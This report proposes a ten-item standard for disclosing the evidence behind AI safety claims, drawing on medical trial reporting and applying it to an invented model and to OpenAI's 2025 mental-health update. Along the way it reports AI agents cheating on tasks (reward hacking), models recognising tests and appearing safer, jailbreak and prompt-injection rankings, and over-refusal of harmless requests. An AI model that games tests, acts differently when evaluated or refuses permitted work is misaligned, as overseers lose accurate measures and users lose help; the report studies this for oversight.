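Medicine has several decades of evidence on whether reporting rules work. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues, *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It compared journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist for trial reports with journals that did not. Trial reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five.

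The largest difference was in reporting whether researchers had concealed the next patient's assignment from the staff enrolling patients. The checklist requires this detail, but authors described it adequately in only 45% of trials in endorsing journals, compared with 22% in the others. The checklist may not have caused the difference, because only four of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals. Many endorsing journals did no more than mention CONSORT in their instructions to authors.

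*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair and colleagues, 2019) tested a stronger measure on papers about animal experiments. The journal *PLOS ONE* required a completed checklist for about half of 1,689 manuscripts. No accepted paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines, and only the description of the animals' housing and care clearly improved. Nobody sent a paper back for being incomplete.

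Reporting improved more where editors enforced the rules. Hopewell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines*, tracked abstracts in five leading journals before and after CONSORT published rules for abstracts. At the two journals whose editors actively enforced the rules, the average number of items reported, out of nine important ones, immediately rose by 1.5. After 23 months it was 5.4, which was 53% above the earlier trend. The other three journals showed no such jump. Two journals are a small sample, but all five had access to the same rules, so the rules alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

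Refusing papers also had a large effect on registration, without any new law. Leading journals announced that they would reject unregistered trials, and gave researchers until September 2005 to register those already under way. The number of trials in the American registry rose 73% that year, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October, according to *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, by Zarin and colleagues.

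The American law on posting trial results allows much larger fines, of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any when researchers checked compliance. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito and colleagues, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had posted results for 41% within the one-year deadline and 64% at any time. Compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018.

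The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug companies as for universities and hospitals. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. Commercial interest was evidently not the main obstacle, and many of the worst sponsors may have lacked staff for the paperwork. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because a few large, well-staffed companies release most of the leading models.

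These studies suggest that a published checklist has a modest effect at best, and that a deadline or an editor who can reject a paper has a larger one. But only the study of animal research was randomised, so the evidence is uneven. AI developers have no equivalent of a journal editor, because they publish system cards on their own websites. California's attorney general and the European Commission can impose penalties, but over a much narrower range of claims. Large customers could refuse to consider a safety claim that lacked a comparator or a failure rate, much as journals refused unregistered trials.

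### Independent safety rankings

Outsiders can also test models directly instead of relying on the developer's report. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index that covers both harmful and harmless requests. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks.

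The final score is an average that gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. This makes models easy to rank but can hide changes in the two rates. If refusals counted for two thirds of the score, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A successor that refused 96% and answered 78% would also score 90, even though it answered 60% fewer harmful requests and refused more than twice as many harmless ones. Anyone checking a safety claim therefore needs the two rates separately.

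Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' interfaces, and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, with no safety filters added. This reasonably approximates what a determined attacker would face, but the developer of a proprietary model could improve its score by adding a filter, without changing the model. The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where people disagree about the right response, and it does not yet test harmful use of software tools. Four of the five tests are public, so developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not.

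Gray Swan, the security company that tested Astra for prompt injection, launched its own public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on the same day. It has 17 tests and 78 reports on individual models. The company keeps its prompts private so that developers can't train on them, so outsiders can't check them either.

The reward hacking test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, down 71% from 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, but well below the older model's rate. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would narrow the interval only to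 a limited extent.

Models rank differently depending on the harm tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, Faisal reported, although they had cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company could choose whichever test suited it, but readers can now look up the results of the others.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised models. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for participants to favour a company. Participants also adapt their attacks to each model, so the competition is less likely to give new models an advantage than a test that uses fixed prompts written to defeat old ones.

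*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures safeguards by the cost of a reliable jailbreak, a unit that may be more useful to policymakers. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who pays the testers

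None of these rankings is fully independent of the companies it ranks. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, to develop the list of risks behind its index. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including Gray Swan but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private tests to developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Zico Kolter, a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, according to Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*. OpenAI mentioned his role at Gray Swan when it announced that he was joining its board.

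An OpenAI model came first in the reward hacking test, and readers should be told about the link alongside that result. The link isn't evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI. Gray Swan is also working with Nvidia on 12 more tests, yet Nvidia's Nemotron had the worst result in the November competition, and attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time in the prompt injection test. A better safeguard would be to have someone with no tie to either company repeat a sample of the tests using the private prompts.

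AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish and follow rules on conflicts of interest. It covers how evaluators operate, not how developers describe the results. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to fit AEF-1. Transluce publishes the share of its income that comes from AI developers and their employees, which is more useful than a general assurance of independence. According to the policy, Anthropic employees gave 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue from their own money, and OpenAI employees gave 6%. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

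### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes don't sell tests to developers, and they may have access to classified expertise. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both among one developer's outside testers, along with Gray Swan, FAR.AI and five others. CAISI examined cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards, and the UK institute examined similar areas. The longest continuous access the developer gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks.

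CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reports that with a common jailbreak, the Chinese company's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation. The evaluation gives both rates, which many launch posts don't. But CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so readers might want a tester from a third country to repeat the comparison.

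These institutes concentrate on national security and seldom check whether a model gives fewer bad answers on topics such as eating disorders. They also depend on developers for access to models that are not yet public. Their results often first appear in the developer's system card, as did the British institute's finding that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated exercises. Staff can also move between testers and developers. For example, Paul Christiano, who has worked at CAISI, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee.

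Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators of all kinds, but that questions remain about how good the science is and how independent the evaluators are. The developers also help to set the terms of assessment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including that developers should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This is sensible for a dangerous flaw, and security researchers commonly do the same. But if the assessor then publishes only the result after the repair, readers will see a low failure rate without learning how many faults the developer's own tests had missed.

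## What a credible safety claim should disclose

Most official guidance on testing language models does not cover the tests behind safety claims. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), explains how to run automated tests. It excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most safety claims rest on one or the other.

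In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to disclose the exact system they tested, its safeguards, the test budget and their checks on the result. Readers of a launch post need much the same information about the developer's own tests, but many developers disclose far less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without naming a test or the failures it found.

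This proposed standard is new but borrows from CONSORT, STREAM and OpenAI's playbook. It applies whenever a developer claims that a released model produces less of some harm than another model. The examples use Larch 2, the invented model with "75% fewer harmful answers", and add details that its announcement left out. Even a short announcement should include the items labeled "launch post".

### The ten items

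1. *Model version and configuration (launch post).* Give the dated version of the new model and state whether customers get the same one. List the reasoning effort, temperature, system prompt, tools and safeguards. Without these details, readers may credit the model with an improvement that came from a filter. For tests with long tasks, include the limit on the model's output. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a rise in the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI.

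   Example: "Larch 2, version of 3 March (the one on sale), temperature 1.0, standard system prompt, product filters off."

2. *Comparator (launch post).* Name the older model and its version, explain the choice, and list any setting that differs between the two models. Readers can then spot a weak comparator, or an old model running at a poor setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each one's best performance, but wants the same grader and criteria for all of them.

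   Example: "Larch 1, version of 10 February, same settings. Most customers will be upgrading from it."

3. *Definition of the harm, grader and grader error.* Define a failure, explain how it relates to the real harm, name the grader, and report how often human experts disagreed with it, separately for each model. Otherwise a change in the grader's mistakes can pass for a change in the model. The choice of grader can matter enormously. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search for standard opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of one model's responses to unsafe prompts. A language model trained as a grader found refusals in 97.5% of the same responses.

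For example, a developer could write, "A failure is a response that breaks our fraud policy, as judged by a language model. Experts who did not know which model wrote each response overturned 4 of the judge's 40 flags for Larch 1 and 1 of its 10 for Larch 2. They also checked 200 responses from each model that the judge had passed, and found one failure in each set."

4. *Source of the prompts.* State who wrote or collected the prompts, when, how the developer selected them, and whether it trained either model on them or on similar ones. This tells readers whether the test consists of the old model's past failures, which would favour the new model. It also warns them if the new model may have practised. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, which would suggest that it had seen the task in training.

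   Example: "An outside fraud investigator wrote all 400 requests in January without seeing either model's answers. We have not trained on them."

5. *Counts, both reductions and an interval (launch post).* Give the number of failures and tests for each model, the absolute and relative reductions, and a confidence interval for each reduction. The counts stop a large percentage from hiding a tiny change, and the intervals show how much of the change could be luck. A launch post needs only the two rates and the number of tests.

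For example, a report could state that "Larch 1 failed on 40 of 400 (10%) and Larch 2 on 10 of 400 (2.5%), an absolute reduction of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 10.8) and a relative reduction of 75% (51% to 87%)."

6. *Every planned test.* List all the tests that the developer planned for the comparison, including those it dropped or changed and those on which the new model did worse. Mark any that it added later. A developer that follows this rule can't publish its best five results out of twenty as if they were the only ones.

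For example, a developer could write, "On 20 February, we planned 12 tests. Larch 2 did better on eight and worse on three. The self-harm result worsened most, from 2.0% to 3.5%. We dropped the remaining test because its software failed. The appendix has every result."

7. *Over-refusal and other costs (launch post).* Report how often each model refuses harmless requests on the same subject, and any other loss, such as unfinished tasks or slower answers. A model can reduce its harmful answers simply by refusing more of everything.

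Example: "Larch 2 refused 48 of 400 harmless questions about fraud (12%) and Larch 1 refused 8 of 400 (2%), an increase of 10 points (6.5 to 13.5)."

8. *Evaluation awareness.* Report how often each model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, how the developer detected this, and the failure rates without those cases. If the new model recognises tests more often, it may look safer than it is. The method matters because awareness is hard to define. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that chat or control robots, labelled the same reasoning in three ways. It used one classifier with its original instructions, then with instructions that also counted hedged suspicion, and finally gave the new instructions to a different classifier.

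For example, a developer could write, "A classifier flagged 24 of Larch 1's 400 responses and 56 of Larch 2's 400 as showing that the model suspected a test. Excluding those responses, Larch 1 failed on 39 of 376 (10.4%) and Larch 2 on 10 of 344 (2.9%)."

9. *Rate in production traffic.* Estimate how often the failure occurs with real users, or state that the rate is unknown. Readers might otherwise assume that one real request in ten used to produce a harmful answer, when the test contained only requests for help with fraud.

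   Example: "Unknown. By 30 April we will report a rate from a random sample of real conversations."

10. *Testers, access and corrections.* Name whoever ran the test, who paid them, and what access they had and for how long. After publication, add every correction with its date and both the old and the new value. This lets readers judge the testers' independence, and means that a revised figure can't silently replace the one that people have already quoted.

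For example, a disclosure could read, "Our own safety team ran the test. An outside laboratory, which we paid, repeated 100 prompts during ten days of access to the final version. Correction, 14 March: we removed two duplicate prompts, which changed Larch 1's result from 41 of 402 to 40 of 400."

### Checking a claim against its entries

Readers can use these entries to check the arithmetic, and the third also lets them correct the headline figure for grader error. After the experts overturned four flags, Larch 1 had 36 confirmed failures. One miss in 200 suggests about two more failures among its 360 passed responses, for a total of 38. The same steps give about 11 for Larch 2, so the corrected reduction is 71% instead of 75%.

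That estimate is less certain than it looks. Larch 2's grader passed 390 responses. Experts regraded a random 200 of them and found one missed failure, which is compatible with as many as eight missed failures among all 390. Larch 2 would then have 17 failures, and the reduction would be about 55%. To rule this out, the company's experts would have to regrade the other 190 responses as well. Grader checks on a safe model therefore need a large sample of passed responses, because a few missed failures can double a small failure count.

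The fifth entry gives intervals for the reductions because the two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. Their intervals overlap, so the second may be no better than the first. That conclusion is correct, since the interval for the difference runs from about 6 points worse to 14 points better, but the same reasoning can fail in other cases. If Larch 2 had failed on 24 of 400 prompts, its interval would be 3.7% to 8.3% and Larch 1's would be 7.1% to 12.9%. These overlap, yet the interval for the reduction would be 0.2 to 7.8 points.

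The over-refusal entry could change a customer's decision. Youden's J, a common summary of how well a test separates two groups, is here the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores zero. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 although it refused about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model tested but had a J close to zero, so it barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

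If we count every response that was not a failure as a refusal, Larch 1's J is 90 − 2 = 88 points, and Larch 2's is 97.5 − 12 = 85.5. By this measure, the model claimed to be safer is slightly worse. J treats a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad, which is wrong for most subjects, so it can't replace the two rates. But a bank that wants to answer its customers' questions about scams might reasonably keep Larch 1.

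### The headline sentence

The headline is the sentence that people will quote, so it has to make sense without the card. It must include the test, the comparator and both rates:

> In [test and number of prompts], [with or without] product safeguards, [new model] [did the harmful thing] in [rate] of cases, compared with [rate] for [comparator and version].

For Larch 2, the claim would then read: "In a test of 400 requests for help with fraud, without product filters, Larch 2 gave harmful answers in 2.5% of cases, compared with 10% for the February version of Larch 1." This is much longer than "75% fewer harmful answers", but it still fits in one sentence. The company can add the 75% figure as long as the two rates come first.

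A developer with results for several configurations should base its headline on the one most of its customers get. If the filters cut the failures to four for Larch 1 and three for Larch 2, the headline would give failure rates of 1% and 0.75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company might prefer the larger gap from the test without filters, and could report it in the next sentence as evidence about the model itself, but people who buy the product with its filters would see little of that improvement.

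If the new model never failed in testing, the claim should include the upper limit from the rule of three. For 400 independent prompts, the claim could read "no failures in 400, so the true failure rate could be up to about 0.75%".

A claim that a model is "safer" should name the harm. The Larch test could support "safer against requests for help with fraud", but "safer" alone would also cover self-harm, where Larch 2 did worse.

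### What a short launch post needs

Many readers of a medical trial see only its abstract, so the CONSORT group published a separate 17-item checklist for abstracts in 2008, as *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts* explains. The checklist seems to have had some effect. *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials* compared abstracts from 2005–2007 and 2014–2016 in five leading surgical journals, and found that the average number of adequately reported items rose from 6.14 to 8.11. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement in reporting.

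Even in the later period, none of the surgical abstracts adequately reported the trial's funding. If authors leave out that much of a list written for abstracts, developers would probably follow a long list for launch posts no more closely. The smallest useful set is therefore the four items with the "launch post" label, which fit into a headline and one more sentence. The headline gives the configuration, the comparator and the rates. The next sentence gives the side effect: "Larch 2 also refused 12% of harmless questions about fraud, up from 2%." A link to the full entries should follow.

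A post that makes a general safety claim should also disclose the result that worsened most. If a company calls Larch 2 "our safest model yet", for example, it should mention that self-harm failures rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. A company that writes only about fraud can leave its other test results to the card.

### Disclosure and misuse

Model cards help well-meaning users find models with good safeguards, but also help offenders find models with weak ones. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem for sexual abuse images of children, and the problem applies equally to weapons and fraud.

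Most of the ten items would be of little use to an offender, who learns nothing from a confidence interval or the date of a comparator. The dangerous material is mainly the prompts, the attack methods and the harmful responses. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the general public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer of the model. A safety claim could follow that pattern, with a public card and a restricted annex:

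| Material | Public card | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Author, number, subjects and one redacted example | All the prompts |
| Attacks | General type and number of attempts | The working attacks |
| Grader | Definition of a failure and error rates | Full instructions with harmful examples |
| Responses | Number of failures | The harmful responses |

An independent body would read the annex and publish a statement about it. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) allows this, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends outside assessments to confirm developers' safety claims. The statement has to be specific, such as "We read all 400 prompts and they match the public description," because "we reviewed the evaluation" could mean almost anything.

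The failure rates are harder to protect because they belong in the public card. For example, an offender who read that Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on biological weapons would know where to try. A determined offender would probably find the weakness anyway by testing several models, and a developer can repair a serious fault before publishing the old rate beside the new one. But nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the objection has no complete answer for those models. The developer could give the exact rate to a government institute and publish only that the model did worse, but this would make the card less precise.

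### Changing policies and graders

When policies, graders or test sets change between two cards, the remedy is to rerun the old model under the current ones. Suppose Larch 1's own card had reported 15% failures under a stricter policy. Comparing that figure with Larch 2's 2.5% would give an 83% reduction, but the true reduction with both models under the same policy is 75%.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has shown that re-evaluating models after a test changes is practical. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software, it reported the change and evaluated models again under the new set-up. If only the policy or the grader has changed, developers can more easily regrade the responses they stored from the last release.

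If a company loosens its policy so that partial help with fraud no longer counts as a failure, both models will look better, and comparing them in a rerun won't show why. The company should therefore grade the same responses under both policies once, when it makes the change, and publish both results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

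### Fast releases

Even a company that releases a model every few weeks has time to write ten entries per claim. By the time it can announce a 75% reduction, it must already know the counts, the comparator, the prompts and the grader, and writing them down takes minutes. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The company could also reuse much of the text in later releases.

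Most of the added work is human regrading. For the Larch test, experts had to read 50 flagged and 400 passed responses. At eight minutes each, that is 60 hours, or two and a half working days for three people. A company could do it while other tests are still running. Regrading biological or chemical tests would take longer because the responses are more technical and few people are qualified to judge them.

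Checks of this kind can change a result substantially. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successes, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A company that doesn't have time for such a review can still release its model, but it should not announce the percentage until the review is done.

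Some entries can reasonably be incomplete on launch day. The new model has had little or no production traffic by then, so "unknown" is often the only accurate answer to the ninth item. Measuring the failure rate later takes a lot of work if failures are rare. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, a developer needs about 30,000 random conversations without one. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag about 300 of these, and people would have to check every flagged conversation.

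Lack of time remains an obstacle to outside testing. An evaluator with a few days of access can repeat a sample of prompts but probably won't have time to design a new test. A company can disclose that its testers had only three days, but that doesn't remove the limit on what they could test.

### Box-ticking

Developers could fill in all ten entries without telling readers much, and research on animal experiments gives some reason to expect this. When a journal required authors to submit a completed checklist, Hair and colleagues found hardly any improvement in the papers. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018. Of these, 18 reported that they complied with the guidelines behind that checklist, but none fully did. Three papers included a completed checklist, and some of the answers did not match the paper, such as animal welfare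 assessments marked "not relevant".

The same study, however, cites research showing that mandatory checklists improved reporting in ten *Nature* journals compared with other journals. Editors' enforcement may explain the difference.

Specific questions can make empty answers harder to give. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions instead of asking vaguely whether a report describes how the test was developed. The ten items follow the same principle. A developer could answer "yes" to "Was the grader validated?" after reading a dozen responses. If it has to report how many of the grader's flags experts overturned, such as 4 of 40, it must either have experts review the flags or invent a number, which an employee, an outside tester or a regulator could expose as false.

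Nobody should combine the ten items into a score, because a claim with nine complete entries and no comparator would get 90% and still be worthless. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT 2025 "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", for much the same reason. ISED cautions that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming, so developers should be free to explain why an item doesn't apply.

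This objection is only partly answered, because good questions do not ensure accurate answers, and no editor can reject a system card. Reuel and colleagues also point out that developers have not widely adopted forms that have to be filled in by hand. Testing software could export the model version, settings and counts automatically, which would save labour and prevent copying errors, but it could not assess whether the comparator was chosen for a good reason.

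### The risk that companies publish less

A strict standard could discourage disclosure. Critics can attack a company that publishes six of the ten items for the four it omits, while a company that publishes none may escape notice. To avoid that criticism, the first company could claim only that its model is "significantly safer" and leave out the numbers.

The standard is meant to limit this in two ways. It applies to vague claims as well as precise ones, so "significantly safer" fails all ten items, and a disclosure with six complete entries is clearly better. It also accepts "unknown" and "not tested" as answers, so a developer never has to withhold a claim merely because its evidence is incomplete. Reuel and colleagues took a similar approach with their Evaluation Cards, which remain useful when many fields are empty. Critics could help by comparing companies with one another before comparing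 them with an ideal.

There is little evidence on whether this would be enough. Large customers could ask for the ten entries before signing a contract, but those who mainly want the most capable model may not insist. Of the five objections, this one has the weakest reply. The standard also doesn't cover a company that makes no safety claim, and only a law could require that company to report its results.

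### When the test measures the wrong thing

A developer could complete all ten entries truthfully for a test that has little to do with the harm. Suppose the 400 fraud prompts all ask openly for help in cheating someone. Real fraudsters might ask for a polite payment reminder from a bank, or a translation of a letter about an inheritance, without saying what it is for. If Larch 2 helped with these as readily as Larch 1, the fall from 10% to 2.5% would be real but would not hinder fraudsters.

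Disclosure makes this kind of mistake easier to find. A police officer who reads the third and fourth items could point out that few criminals write such requests. Nobody could do that from "75% fewer harmful answers" alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to justify a test's relevance to the real world, and the third item requires a short version of that justification.

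A reasonable argument can still be wrong. Doctors expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives, but a trial that counted deaths among patients taking them showed otherwise. A similar study of fraud involving language models would have to count victims, and few victims could tell whether a model wrote the letter that deceived them.

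## The proposed standard applied to a 2025 OpenAI announcement

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to GPT-5 had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". The announcement is a good case for applying the ten items because OpenAI published an unusual amount of evidence with it, including an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI also had a strong interest in the result. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were suing the company, and according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, they had just accused it of weakening its protections against self-harm to keep users engaged.

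### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deployed the update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to write guides to good and bad responses in three areas: severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. For example, if a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the response should take the fear seriously without confirming the belief. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and to evaluate it. A response counted as a failure if it did not "fully comply" with the guides, so failures could range from clumsy replies to dangerous ones.

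OpenAI also changed the product around the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and started moving some sensitive conversations to other models. It had announced this routing on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In late September, Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company was testing a system that could switch models for a single message.

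### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI estimated failures in production traffic, had clinicians rate responses to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The percentages in brackets in the last column follow from the compliance rates:

| Area | Production traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Compliance on automated tests, August's GPT-5 to the update |
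|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% fewer failures | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 27% to 92% (89% fewer failures) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 77% to 91% (61% fewer) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50% to 97% (94% fewer) |

All nine results were better after the update, so ChatGPT very probably did improve. OpenAI took its headline from the production column, although the automated tests gave larger reductions in two of the three areas. This was reasonable, since production traffic is closest to what users experience. The 65–80% range is the spread between the three areas, but a reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval.

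For psychosis and mania, the reduction is 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the column. The comparator, prompts and grader differ between columns.

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, which should have made the improvement look larger. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that OpenAI had already claimed in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that figure and the clinicians' 39% both held on one test, then for every 100 failures by GPT-4o, August's GPT-5 would have had at most 75 and the updated version 61. The update itself would have removed no more than 19% of the remaining failures. This is only a rough check because the two figures come from different tests, but the older comparator can't explain why the clinicians found the smallest improvement.

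The choice of prompts explains some of the difference between the production and automated test results. OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty, which can favour the newer model, partly through regression to the mean. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large such effects can be. It used real conversations selected because chatbots had shown harmful behaviour towards people with delusions. Of the original responses, 86.2% were positive on the measures of delusional behaviour. At least 64% of those responses came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o's rate was only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations. OpenAI avoided most of this bias by running the August version of GPT-5 on its new tests, though some may remain.

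The graders also differed. In the automated tests, a language model checked responses against OpenAI's policies, which the company had also been training the new model to follow. Clinicians may care about things the policies miss. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), from a separate project on chatbots' handling of suicide risk, provides some evidence that automated graders are more lenient. The automated judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice", in 88% of its ratings, while clinicians gave it in 46% of theirs.

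But the clinicians' figure may understate the improvement. They agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses, and random errors in ratings make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses independently, two of them would agree about 74% of the time. A true 65% reduction in failures, from 50% to 17.5% of responses, would then look like a reduction of about 45%, from 50% to about 27%. Such errors could therefore account for much of the gap between 39% and 65%.

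### The ten items

The proposed standard did not exist in 2025, so an incomplete entry does not mean that OpenAI broke a rule. The table covers the announcement and the card together, but an item that belongs in a launch post counts as missing if the announcement omits it.

| Item | Status | Given | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and configuration | Partly disclosed | Date of the update | System prompt, temperature, effect of routing |
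| 2. Comparator | Partly disclosed | Version of 15 August (in a footnote), GPT-4o for the clinicians | Reason for using two comparators |
| 3. Definition, grader and grader error | Partly disclosed | Outline of the guides, clinicians' agreement | Full guides, error rate of the automated grader |
| 4. Source of the prompts | Partly disclosed | Deliberately difficult cases | Which models had failed them, any overlap with training |
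| 5. Counts, reductions and intervals | Partly disclosed | Sample sizes, both rates for the automated tests | Both rates for the other evidence, all intervals |
| 6. Every planned test | Partly disclosed | A card that includes declines | List of planned tests |
| 7. Over-refusal and other costs | Missing | Nothing in the announcement | How often the model treats a harmless conversation as a crisis |
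| 8. Evaluation awareness | Missing | Nothing | Rates for both models |
| 9. Rate in production traffic | Partly disclosed | Relative reductions, how common the conversations are | Failure rate before and after |
| 10. Testers, access and corrections | Partly disclosed | Clinicians from OpenAI's own network | Payment, whether they knew which model they were rating |

Some gaps matter little. Evaluation awareness is very unlikely to have affected the production figures, because the users were real. The most serious omission is the failure rate in production, since the headline depends on it.

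OpenAI did publish how common these conversations are, which few people outside the company could have estimated. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The shares of messages were 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%. (The 0.05% includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

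0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. Assuming the 65% reduction applied to people as well as responses, the announcement is compatible with very different outcomes. If one in ten of these people used to receive a failing response each week, the number would have dropped from 120,000 to 42,000, but if one in a thousand did, it would have dropped from 1,200 to 420.

OpenAI had reason to be cautious because, as it acknowledged in a footnote, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the conversations are this rare. But that uncertainty also affects the prevalence figures, which OpenAI published with a warning that they might change materially. It could have published the failure rates with the same warning.

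A hospital study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, put the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013% and said this converged with OpenAI's figures. The match is probably a coincidence, because the study searched patients' records for psychosis that chatbots had made worse, while OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania regardless of cause.

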